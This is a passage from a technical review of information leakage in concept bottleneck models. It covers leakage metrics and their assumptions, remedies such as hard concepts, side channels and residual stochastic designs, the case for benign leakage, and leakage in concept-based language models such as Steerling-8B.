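where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score of the true labels, which keeps the result at or below 1. For example, suppose that a model has three concepts. The true labels score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as concepts are added, and the learned values score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average gap is 0.133 and Z is 0.333, so LEAK is 0.4. The learned values have closed 40% of the distance between the true labels and perfect prediction. The classifiers are linear, so this score misses leaked information that only a more flexible predictor could use.

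Shuffled-concept tests, like the one in the previous section, measure how much a model design can leak when its concepts are meaningless. Shuffling preserves how common each concept is and which concepts occur together. In November 2026, Park applied such a test to a new design, the latent class concept bottleneck model. Correcting one concept in this model also updates its predictions for related concepts, which might have given information a new way to leak. But on the task with 100 classes, the model's accuracy fell to chance, 1%. The stochastic concept bottleneck model, a competing design that also links concepts, reached 5%. Both are far below the 65.3% of the model with continuous concept values.

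Such a test requires retraining the model, so it cannot measure how much a particular unit leaks after normal training. Park therefore also compared a normally trained model's accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when every concept is set to its true value. If the model uses the concepts as intended, the true values should raise its accuracy. They did so for the latent class model, the stochastic model and a model with hard concepts, but sharply lowered the accuracy of the model with continuous values. The "true" concepts in these tests came from an automated system that matches images with text, so they may contain errors.

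### Predicting the effect of interventions

Leakage matters in practice partly because it can cause a model's predictions to get worse when its concept values are corrected. Parisini and colleagues used this effect to validate their leakage scores. They replaced all of a model's concept values with the true ones and measured its accuracy, then subtracted that from the accuracy of a final predictor trained on true concepts. A large difference means that the model's own final predictor depended on something other than the true concepts.

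Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this problem. On synthetic images of 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted the concepts and the answer perfectly. When given the true concepts, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 67 percentage points below the reference predictor. Both leakage scores correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

They also calculated how closely each score tracked this loss across models with different concept formats and different weights on the concept loss. They used eight datasets: two versions each of three synthetic tasks, plus photographs of birds and of skin lesions. For comparison, they included the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure that uses small neural networks to predict each true concept from the other units.

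| Score | Correlation with the loss (range over eight datasets) | Datasets where it was statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task leakage | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 |
| Interconcept leakage | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 |
| Oracle Impurity Score | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 |

The concepts-task score was the best predictor overall. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperformed the older Oracle Impurity Score on every dataset, but on three of the eight, the correlation was slightly lower for interconcept leakage than for the older score. The older score was also well above zero for models with hard concepts and independent training, which cannot leak, whereas both new scores were close to zero.

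Even the concepts-task score, which has a correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models there. Some of that correlation may arise because a low weight on the concept loss makes the concepts less accurate as well as leakier. The comparison of two equally accurate models is stronger evidence, because concept accuracy cannot explain the difference between them.

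### A near-zero score for a model that bypasses its concepts

All of these information scores describe the values in the concept units, but they don't measure whether the model uses those values to reach its answer. In an example where this matters, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026, *Measuring What Matters*) trained four architectures to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types using concepts such as foot shape. The concept list was incomplete because some foot shapes in the test images had not appeared in training.

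They computed Parisini and colleagues' two scores for each architecture, using a single training run. In a separate test, they selected robots for which a correction seemed likely to change the answer, and replaced the model's concept values with its predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing other information that the values carried.

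| Architecture | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model makes its initial prediction directly from an encoding of the image and switches to its concepts only after someone intervenes. This is the only reason it looks almost free of leakage. Its concept units may be clean, but they don't explain its answers. When Skirzyński and colleagues used concept labels from automated systems instead, replacing the values with the model's own rounded predictions lowered its score by 40 to 45 points.

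Testing only whether true concepts improve accuracy would also have missed this. With the incomplete concept list, correcting the concepts raised the energy-based model's accuracy from 74.0% to 84.3%. By contrast, the standard model's final predictor doesn't appear to use the extra information in its concept probabilities, since rounding them did not affect its accuracy.

The same mistake is possible within a single concept. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a probability and a vector (a list of numbers), and the final predictor takes the vector as input. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger training on the concept labels reduced leakage in the probabilities but increased the information that each vector held about other concepts. Measuring only the probabilities would therefore suggest that leakage had fallen, even though it had risen in the vectors that the predictor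 uses.

Measuring leakage in the vectors is harder because the errors of mutual information estimators depend on how many numbers a quantity contains. Subtracting the information in a single yes-or-no label from the information in a 16-number vector would mix these errors with any real leakage. Parisini and colleagues instead compared vectors across models without subtracting the true concept's information. This comparison can show that one model's vectors carry more information than another's, but not how much of that information is leakage.

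### What the measures assume

All of these measures except interconcept leakage depend on one fixed task. The concepts-task and conditional measures can both be zero when a toxicity unit carries information about whether a comment is political, if politics is irrelevant to the task of deciding which comments to hide. A different final predictor, trained to recommend political articles, could still use that information. The interconcept score would detect this leakage only if politics were one of the labeled concepts.

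The measures also depend on correct labels. Suppose a true concept determines a balanced yes-or-no answer, but annotators mislabel 10% of the examples at random. The recorded labels carry only 0.53 bits about the answer, while a unit that detects the concept perfectly carries 1 bit. The concepts-task score would wrongly show a leak of 0.47. Skirzyński and colleagues found annotation errors or uncertainty in six of the ten datasets that papers on concept bottleneck models use most, including the bird photographs.

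The list of concepts must also be complete. In the quotation example, the conditional measure counts 1 bit of leakage among toxic comments. If someone adds a true "quotation" label to the list, the measure falls to zero, although the toxicity unit has not changed. The measure therefore depends on which concepts people chose to label.

An incomplete list of concepts can also make a model leak more. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and retrained, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the final predictor was too simple for the task. A developer therefore can't tell from a high leakage score alone whether to add concepts or use a more flexible predictor.

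Finally, the methods become impractical with many concepts. The 112 bird attributes form 6,216 pairs for the interconcept score, and the Oracle Impurity Score needs a separate network for each direction of each pair. An SAE with two million latents would have about two trillion pairs, and hardly any of its latents would have true labels.

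## Ways to reduce leakage, and the case for keeping some

Most remedies for leakage lower a model's accuracy if its list of concepts is incomplete, meaning that the input contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack (I(Y; X | C) > 0). Only leakage can then raise accuracy above the limit set by the true concepts, as in the earlier comment filter that had no "quotation" unit. Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on unintended patterns that happen to predict the answer.

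*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared complete and incomplete lists of concepts. With all 112 bird concepts, a jointly trained model with soft concepts identified species with 71.0% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary network. With a random quarter of the concepts, its accuracy was 56.5%, while the ordinary network's stayed at 71%. Soft values can leak information, but here they did not make up for the missing concepts.

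### Hard concepts

The strictest common remedy combines hard concepts with independent training, so the label predictor never learns to use extra information in the predicted values. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that hard values can still leak unintended information through irrelevant concepts, much as 100 random boundaries helped to separate odd digits from even ones in the earlier experiment.

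Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much reducing leakage hurts performance on two tasks with complete concept lists. One was the bird task, and the other was predicting a hospital patient's early warning score, from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Their concept accuracy counts an example as correct only if every concept is right.

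| Model | Birds: species | Birds: all concepts | Hospital: score | Hospital: all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 38.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 32.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |
| Hard, predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% |

With λ = 0.01, the soft model identified 82.1% of the birds but predicted all the concepts correctly for only one image in a thousand. Models with hard concepts scored 3.2 percentage points lower than the best soft models on birds and 1.4 points lower on the hospital task. The bird figure probably understates the loss in performance from using hard concepts, because the hard models had a more flexible label predictor than the soft ones.

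Part of the lost accuracy comes from predicting each concept separately. Suppose a photo is too blurred to show whether an animal has fur or scales. A hard model that gives each a probability of 0.5 and draws the two values separately will choose both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues instead predicted the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction depends on the earlier ones. If the model draws "fur", it can then make "scales" very unlikely. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds and all of it on the hospital task, but training was slower, with each pass through the hospital data taking 173 seconds instead of 27.

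### Side channels

Predicting concepts in sequence can't supply information that is missing from the concept list. For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabeled yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for birds. In training, the label predictor receives the true concepts and the side channel's values, so the side channel is useful mainly for what the concepts leave out. These models matched the accuracy of jointly trained soft models. Correcting their concepts also worked about as well as in a model trained on the full list, except when the bird models had only one or two groups of concepts.

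A further small network estimates the side channel's values from the concepts alone. A developer can use these estimates to make predictions without any information that bypasses the concepts, although accuracy then falls back to that of a model without a side channel. Comparing the two kinds of prediction gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

This is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead limit the side channel by randomly switching all of it off during training. This encourages the model to use its concepts where they are enough. The side channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts couldn't identify.

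A model can also have an unintended bypass. Many recent image models compute their concepts as weighted sums of an image encoder's outputs, and the answer as weighted sums of the concepts. These two steps amount to a single weighted sum, so with enough concepts, what the concepts mean makes little difference to accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained over 85% accuracy on a 100-class image task using random strings of letters as concepts. They prevent the two steps from merging by adding a nonlinear step to the concept predictor. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but doesn't limit how much information each unit carries.

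### Stochastic and residual models

Stochastic concept bottleneck models use a joint Gaussian distribution for the concepts' logits, so correcting one concept also shifts the concepts that vary with it. The label predictor receives only zeros and ones drawn from this distribution, and the design leaked only slightly in Park's shuffled-label test. The predictor still can't use information missing from the concept list.

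Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add unlabeled variables, called residuals, to the same distribution. A correction then updates the residuals too. With one concept and one residual, the average residual logit changes by

(covariance of the two logits / variance of the concept's logit) × change in the concept's logit.

Suppose the concept's logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the residual's logit. A correction that raises the concept's logit from −1 to 3 then raises the residual's logit by 2. In most side-channel designs, the same correction would not change the residual.

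Marcou and colleagues tested the design with 20 residuals on the bird task and on a task with 50 kinds of animal. The table gives accuracy before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
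| Hard concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The strict designs lose almost no accuracy when the concept list is complete, but they lose about 24 points with nine animal concepts. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine concepts reaches only 76.2%, so the residual model's 91.8% has to come partly from information outside the list. The bird result is less clear because the hard model's low score also reflects mistakes in predicting the concepts. With the true values of 22 concepts, a classifier reaches 84.9%, more than any of the models achieved from the photos.

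### What happens when someone corrects a leaky unit

Correcting a unit deletes any extra information its old value carried. In the filter example, the toxicity unit marks a quotation of abuse by outputting 0.90 instead of 0.99. If a moderator confirms that a quotation's wording is toxic by setting the unit to 1, the correct concept value produces the wrong decision, because the label predictor has learned to hide comments with values that high. Havasi and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where jointly and sequentially trained soft models still made mistakes after every concept was set to its true value, while hard and independently trained models improved.

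Side channels and concept embeddings keep the leaked information when someone corrects a concept. That information can then cause errors on unusual inputs, a problem that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Both vectors depend on the image, so if the image is noisy, they may be unlike any the label predictor received in training, even after someone has corrected every concept.

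Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding black and white specks to test images. With all concepts corrected, the embedding model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The standard concept bottleneck model reached the same accuracy on both, because each correction inserts a fixed value that doesn't depend on the image.

MixCEM gives each concept two fixed vectors and adds an image-dependent residual to them. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted concept probability p. The model keeps 92% of the residual when p is 0.99, 12% when p is 0.7, and none when p is 0.5. This reduces leakage on noisy images, where concept predictions tend to be less certain.

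On clean bird images with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was about as accurate as the embedding model (74.5% and 74.4%). With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, both did badly, at 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the embedding model. MixCEM's advantage was greater after corrections, with accuracy improving by up to about 48% over the embedding model on noisy animal images with an incomplete concept list. The method depends on a person being able to recognise the concepts in a degraded image. With incomplete lists, it did not always restore the accuracy that corrections achieve on clean images.

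### The argument for benign leakage

Researchers usually treat leakage as a defect, arguing that it makes corrections unreliable, hides the reasons for a prediction and encourages shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the first two points in the 2026 paper defending leakage. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy, and its concepts can't fully explain the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a concern, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks.

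The paper defines benign leakage by splitting each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ. It sets two conditions:

- Sufficiency requires I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together contain all the information about the answer that the true concepts leave out.
- Localization requires I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where "−i" means all the other concepts. The part that a correction changes should add as much information about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

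To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual objective:

L = L_task + λ_c L_concept + λ_int L_int.

L_int is the model's loss on the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. As λ_int grows, the label predictor's training approaches independent training, except that the predictor can also use the residuals. Some older designs are trained similarly. The side-channel models of Havasi and colleagues learn to predict the answer from true concepts, and concept embedding models set randomly chosen concepts to their true values during training.

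The paper proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency, but the proof assumes that corrections are already localized. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training should produce this localization because it favours simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this argument, an ordinary network trained with L_int but no concept loss became responsive to corrections at chosen neurons. Those neurons also ranked images by their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

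The main example is a bird model with 22 concept units and 500 unlabeled units. With L_int it identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unlabeled units. Its concept predictions were almost as good (AUC 0.937 against 0.939), and it gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independently trained models. This shows that the labeled units kept their roles, but the other 500 still matter because they account for most of the gain in accuracy.

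Marcou and colleagues confirmed on the same task that L_int matters. Without it, corrections left the accuracy of a model with 500 residuals almost unchanged. With it, a model with 20 residuals exceeded 90% accuracy after all corrections, which is higher than a linear classifier can reach from the true concepts alone. A model with 500 residuals behaved similarly. Whether a side channel blocks corrections therefore depends on its size and on whether the label predictor trains with true concepts. This may explain why Koh and colleagues expected side channels to block corrections while Havasi and colleagues found that they didn't.

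### Partial corrections

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections. Their proof uses one labeled concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1. In a numerical version, the answer is C + 3U. The residual is 0 if the predicted concept equals U and 1 if they differ, so the label predictor has to compare the residual with the concept to work out U.

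Suppose that C and U are both 1, so the answer is 4, but the model predicts the concept as 0. The residual is then 1. The label predictor correctly infers that U is 1 and outputs 0 + 3 = 3, an error of 1. Now someone corrects the concept to 1. The residual is still 1, so the label predictor infers that U differs from the corrected concept and is therefore 0. It outputs 1, an error of 3. Localization holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds as closely as desired if the concept predictor is wrong rarely enough. Replacing the 3 with a larger number can make the correction arbitrarily harmful.

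This example shows that meeting the definition does not guarantee useful corrections, although Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representations alone could ensure them. The example does not count against the training objective. It has only one concept, so correcting that concept corrects the whole list, and L_int would penalise the resulting error.

A user will rarely check every concept, but L_int covers only the case where all of them are correct. Verghese and colleagues tested this objective by measuring the average loss after each correction in a sequence. They call a sequence harmful if the loss rises above its starting value at any intermediate point. On artificial data with five labeled concepts, 84% of sequences were harmful when training included no protection. The share of harmful sequences and the harm after all five corrections both rose as the answer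 depended more on unlabeled concepts.

For the bird task, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction for each model. Without L_int, correcting everything raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With L_int it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of sequences still contained a harmful point. They then added a second term, L_mono, which penalises any increase in loss when one more concept receives its true value:

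L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections barely changed, at 77.9% with neither term, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both. The concept predictions were slightly worse than with neither term.

Most sequences did some harm, but the harm was smaller than the 91.2% figure suggests. With L_int alone, the largest increase in loss during a sequence averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full corrections caused without L_int. Adding L_mono cut it to 0.0004. These are averages over test images, however, so larger errors on particular images can cancel out.

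### Benign leakage when the aim is to switch something off

Leaked information helps correction but hinders suppression. A correction supplies a concept's true value, and the leaked information helps the model reach the right answer. A developer who suppresses toxicity by setting its unit to zero on a toxic comment supplies a false value and wants the output to follow it. Any information about toxicity that reaches the output by another route makes that less likely.

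Sufficiency can make suppression harder. If the people who labeled the training data overlooked veiled threats, and those threats affect the answer, a model that fully meets the sufficiency condition will carry the missing information in its residuals. Setting the toxicity unit to zero leaves that information in place.

Localization gives some protection against leakage. If a residual contained a full copy of a concept, the concept's own unit would add no information, which violates the condition whenever the true concept adds information beyond the other concepts. But the other concepts may already contain that information. Suppose a comment is toxic exactly when it contains an insult, a threat or a slur, and each of these has its own label. The true toxicity label then adds nothing to the other three, so a model could keep a perfect copy of toxicity in its residuals and still satisfy localization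 for the toxicity unit. Setting that unit to zero might not change the output at all. The condition also covers only information about the training task, so it doesn't limit leakage of information that matters only for other uses of the model.

Training with L_int also does not prepare a model for suppression, because it uses only true concept values. The label predictor may never have been trained on a toxic comment with the concept set to zero. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) ran a more relevant test by deliberately supplying false values. It found that models that kept more closely to their concepts improved more with true values and worsened more with false ones. A large loss from false values is encouraging for suppression, since it means the output changes with the unit. The paper cautions that this test measures responsiveness and does not directly measure leakage.

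Espinosa Zarlenga extends the argument to language models and describes steering with an SAE latent that responds to a single concept as benign leakage. This description is reasonable when the aim is to produce a behaviour, because the latent only needs to have an effect. Suppressing a behaviour also requires that nothing else can produce it, and neither condition ensures that.

Some of the designs in this section could help with that. The residual stochastic model adjusts its residuals when someone changes a concept, so turning off toxicity would also shift the unlabeled variables that vary with it. It can miss relationships that the covariance doesn't capture, and Marcou and colleagues warn that the covariance for a given input may be too small to have much effect. The side channels of Havasi and colleagues and of Kalampalikis and colleagues can be disconnected entirely, but the model then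 loses the accuracy they provide. That loss can be large in a language model. When Madsen and colleagues trained a concept-based one without its residual, its score on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Random guessing would score 0.25.

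## Language models built with labeled concept units

No practical list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to choose its next word, so a model with labeled units also needs an unlabeled path to the output. Like the side channels in image models, this path may carry the labeled concepts too. Sun et al. and Madsen et al. both built such language models and tried to keep the labeled concepts out of the unlabeled path.

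### Removing concepts from the unlabeled layer

Sun and colleagues built their text generator on Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion weights. Two small layers take its activations as input in parallel. The concept layer has one neuron per labeled concept, and the "unsupervised" layer has unlabeled neurons. A final linear layer combines the outputs of both into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

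Training fits all these parts together, using five terms:

- The concept loss rewards the concept neurons for matching the labels.
- The token loss rewards the model for predicting the next token.
- A penalty keeps the weights from the concept neurons to the tokens small and mostly zero.
- The detection loss trains an extra linear classifier to identify the concept from the unsupervised layer's output.
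- The entropy loss trains the unsupervised layer to make that classifier give every concept the same probability.

The training is called adversarial because the detection and entropy losses work against each other. Whenever the classifier detects a trace of the concept, the entropy loss trains the unsupervised layer to remove it. If this succeeds, the classifier does no better than chance. The classifier is used only during training and isn't part of the finished model.

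Sun and colleagues tested the design on four datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, using each dataset's classes as the concepts. They set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100-token texts without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether each text matched the chosen concept. They then repeated the test on a model trained without the two adversarial losses.

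| Dataset | Number of concepts | Success by chance | Success with adversarial training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 50% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 25% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7% | 76% | 21% |

Sun and colleagues describe steering without adversarial training as close to random. This description best fits the results on film reviews. The success rate was about twice chance on AG News and about three times chance on DBpedia, so the neurons had some influence there, though far less than with adversarial training.

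Without adversarial training, steering failed even though the concept neurons identified the concept of a DBpedia text 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than with adversarial training. It failed because the final layer could get the same information from the unsupervised layer. The weight penalty probably made this worse by encouraging the final layer to rely on the unsupervised layer, since it applies only to connections from the concept neurons. Setting the "sport" neuron to 100 therefore changes only part of what determines the next word. If the text begins with a sentence about business, the unsupervised layer can keep it on that topic.

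Adversarial training raised the perplexity of the generated text from 59 to 116 on film reviews, and by 7% or less on the other three datasets. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so lower is better.

The method addresses concept information that reaches the output outside its labeled unit, but not units that carry information beyond their labeled concept. Concept neurons can carry this extra information because their outputs are continuous, and training may encourage them to do so because the token loss also updates them. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

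### Concept targets that contain the answer

Sun and colleagues also built a text classifier with many more concepts and no human concept labels. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, which gave 248 concepts for the Yelp data. They then scored how closely each review matched each concept using a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They trained the concept neurons to predict these scores.

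The scores contained many errors, so Sun and colleagues corrected them with the class labels. They set a concept's score to zero if the concept came from the list for one class and the review belonged to another. They also set all negative scores to zero. The correction raised the classifier's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. On Yelp, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

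Part of this gain may come from encoding the review's true class in the concept targets. A positive review that complains about the price now gets a target of zero for "overpriced". Only concepts that belong to the true class can have targets above zero, so one positive target is enough to identify the class.

A leakage score that uses these targets as the true concepts would miss the added information. Suppose that half of all reviews are negative, and that human readers would find a complaint about price in 20% of the negative reviews and 4% of the positive ones. An accurate "overpriced" label would then carry about 0.05 bits of information about the class. If the embedding model gives every review at least a slight similarity to "overpriced", the corrected target is above zero for every negative review and zero for every positive one, so it carries one full bit about the class.

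If the neuron reproduces its target perfectly, it also carries one bit. Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task score would then be 1 − 1 = 0 against the corrected targets, but 0.95 against accurate labels. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's conditional measure would also be zero, whatever the neurons contained, because the targets fully determine the class. A meaningful score requires labels from people who don't know a review's class when they judge whether it mentions high prices.

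One experiment is consistent with this kind of leakage. Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, and the classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly implying that something was overpriced, but not the other 564. Some of the 564 may be labeling errors, but a neuron that also encoded general dissatisfaction would produce the same result.

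Human raters agreed fairly well with the neurons' names, rating them 4.1 out of 5 on average. However, they looked only at each neuron's strongest examples, so they could not have noticed a weak response to something else, such as complaints about rude staff.

### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs presented in August 2026, has 33,732 concepts, compared with at most 14 in the generator of Sun and colleagues. An automated system labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, one short passage at a time. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order.

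Just before the output layer, the model represents each position by a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. A concept module splits this into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The known part, k, is the sum of one learned direction per labeled concept, each multiplied by a probability between 0 and 1. The unknown part, u, has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u. From mid-training onwards, each position uses only its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones.

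The output layer is linear, so a token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. A developer can therefore calculate how much the toxicity concept raised the logit of a particular insult. But the split does not limit what information gets through, because whatever k and u miss goes into ε, and the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. A concept bottleneck in the original sense would discard ε.

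Madsen and colleagues tried discarding the residual in a smaller version of the model, so that every prediction had to come from the known and unknown concepts. Prediction loss was worse from the start and never recovered, and HellaSwag accuracy fell, as described earlier. They could not tell how this loss of performance would grow in a larger model, so they kept the residual. To discourage the model from relying on it, they randomly dropped it during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% in mid-training.

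### The four training losses

The language modeling loss rewards the model for filling in the hidden tokens correctly. The other three losses shape the concept module.

The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. A label states only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model first combines its values for all the hidden tokens in that passage:

probability for the passage = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

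If the toxicity values at three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. Reordering the values doesn't change the result, so the concept loss puts little constraint on where in a toxic passage the concept is active. Its values could depend on an unrelated property, such as whether the missing word is a name, without increasing this loss.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the directions of the labeled concepts. This works as intended only if the labels are complete, because the unknown part also learns to reproduce any concept that the automated system failed to label.

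The independence loss is meant to stop the unknown part from duplicating the known part. It adds up the squared covariances between every number in k and every number in u, where covariance measures how much two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Madsen and colleagues treat the known part as fixed when they calculate the adjustment, so the loss changes only the unknown part and can't remove extra information from a known concept.

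### Substituting the true concepts

Madsen and colleagues recognise that the language modeling loss can push extra information into the known concepts. Independent training would prevent this, but the output layer would then not be trained to handle the model's own predictions.

They compromise by substituting the labeled concepts for the predicted ones some of the time. At the start of pretraining, the output layer always receives the labeled concepts. The probability of substitution falls to 0.5 by the halfway point and stays there for the rest of pretraining. During mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens, it falls to zero.

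In a smaller model with the substitution probability held at 0.5, the directions of the known concepts matched their labels increasingly well, and their score reached about 3.7 on a five-point scale. When the probability fell to zero during pretraining, the score stalled near 2.6, although general capability was unaffected.

In the full model, the score did not fall when mid-training removed the substitution, so the directions seem to have kept their meaning. However, the score measures only the directions, not the probabilities that multiply them. Once the output layer uses only predicted concepts, extra information in those probabilities can lower the language modeling loss on every example. How much extra information they gained during mid-training is unknown.

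### The known and unknown parts overlap late in training

The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules. The average share of hidden tokens had been rising from 20% towards 80%, which left the model little context. Substitution had also become less frequent for both parts, so the output layer depended more on predicted concepts. The problem had not appeared in the smaller test models.

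For mid-training, Madsen and colleagues went back to an even spread of masking rates and added a second penalty on covariance between the known part and the residual. The independence loss fell 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546. It then rose to 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions, even though the penalties were still in place. They suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text, but they did not test this explanation.

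These changes are hard to interpret because the independence loss, unlike a correlation, grows with the size of the known and unknown parts and with the number of hidden tokens in a batch. If both parts grew by 17% while their correlations stayed the same, the loss would rise by 87%, slightly more than it rose during instruction training.

### Can the metrics detect extra information in a known concept?

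Madsen and colleagues evaluate interpretability with four metrics. They describe concept leakage as a failure of interpretability, such as when a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. None of the four metrics would reliably detect this leakage.

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training | Could it detect extra information in a known concept? |
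|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Hardly, because extra information need not change the loss noticeably |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 | Only if the unknown part has a linear copy of it |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 | No, and leakage can improve the score |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 | No, because it uses only the concept's direction |

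The concept loss averages over all 33,732 concepts. If toxicity has a value of 0.90 for one toxic passage and 0.99 for another, the losses on that concept differ by 0.095. This changes the average by about three millionths, too little to show up in a loss of 0.002. A loss that low is also easier to reach than it seems, because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage had ten of them, a model that assigned every concept the same tiny probability would score 0.0027.

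The independence loss compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part. If the "sports" concept carried information about gender that the unknown part lacked, that information would not increase the loss. If both parts carried information about gender, the loss might rise, but it would not show which concept was responsible.

It also detects only linear dependence. Suppose that an unknown concept's contribution, measured from its average, is 0 on harmless text and either +1 or −1, equally often, on toxic text. Its covariance with toxicity is zero, although its size perfectly separates toxic from harmless text. Choosing a word from the logits is not linear, so such a concept could still affect the output, even though Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear test is enough because the output layer is linear. The value +1 could raise the logit of one slur and −1 that of another, so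 that toxic text gets a slur either way. The linear classifier that Sun and colleagues used in adversarial training could miss the same pattern.

Concept contribution is the share of the logits that comes from concepts:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|).

The score of 0.876 after mid-training means that the residual supplied about an eighth of the total on average. The score combines the known and unknown contributions, so it does not measure how much came from labeled concepts. For example, if the known, unknown and residual contributions to a logit were 1, 6 and 1, the score would be 7/8, or 0.875, and it would be the same if they were 6, 1 and 1. The score would also rise if training moved useful but unlabeled information from the residual into the known concepts.

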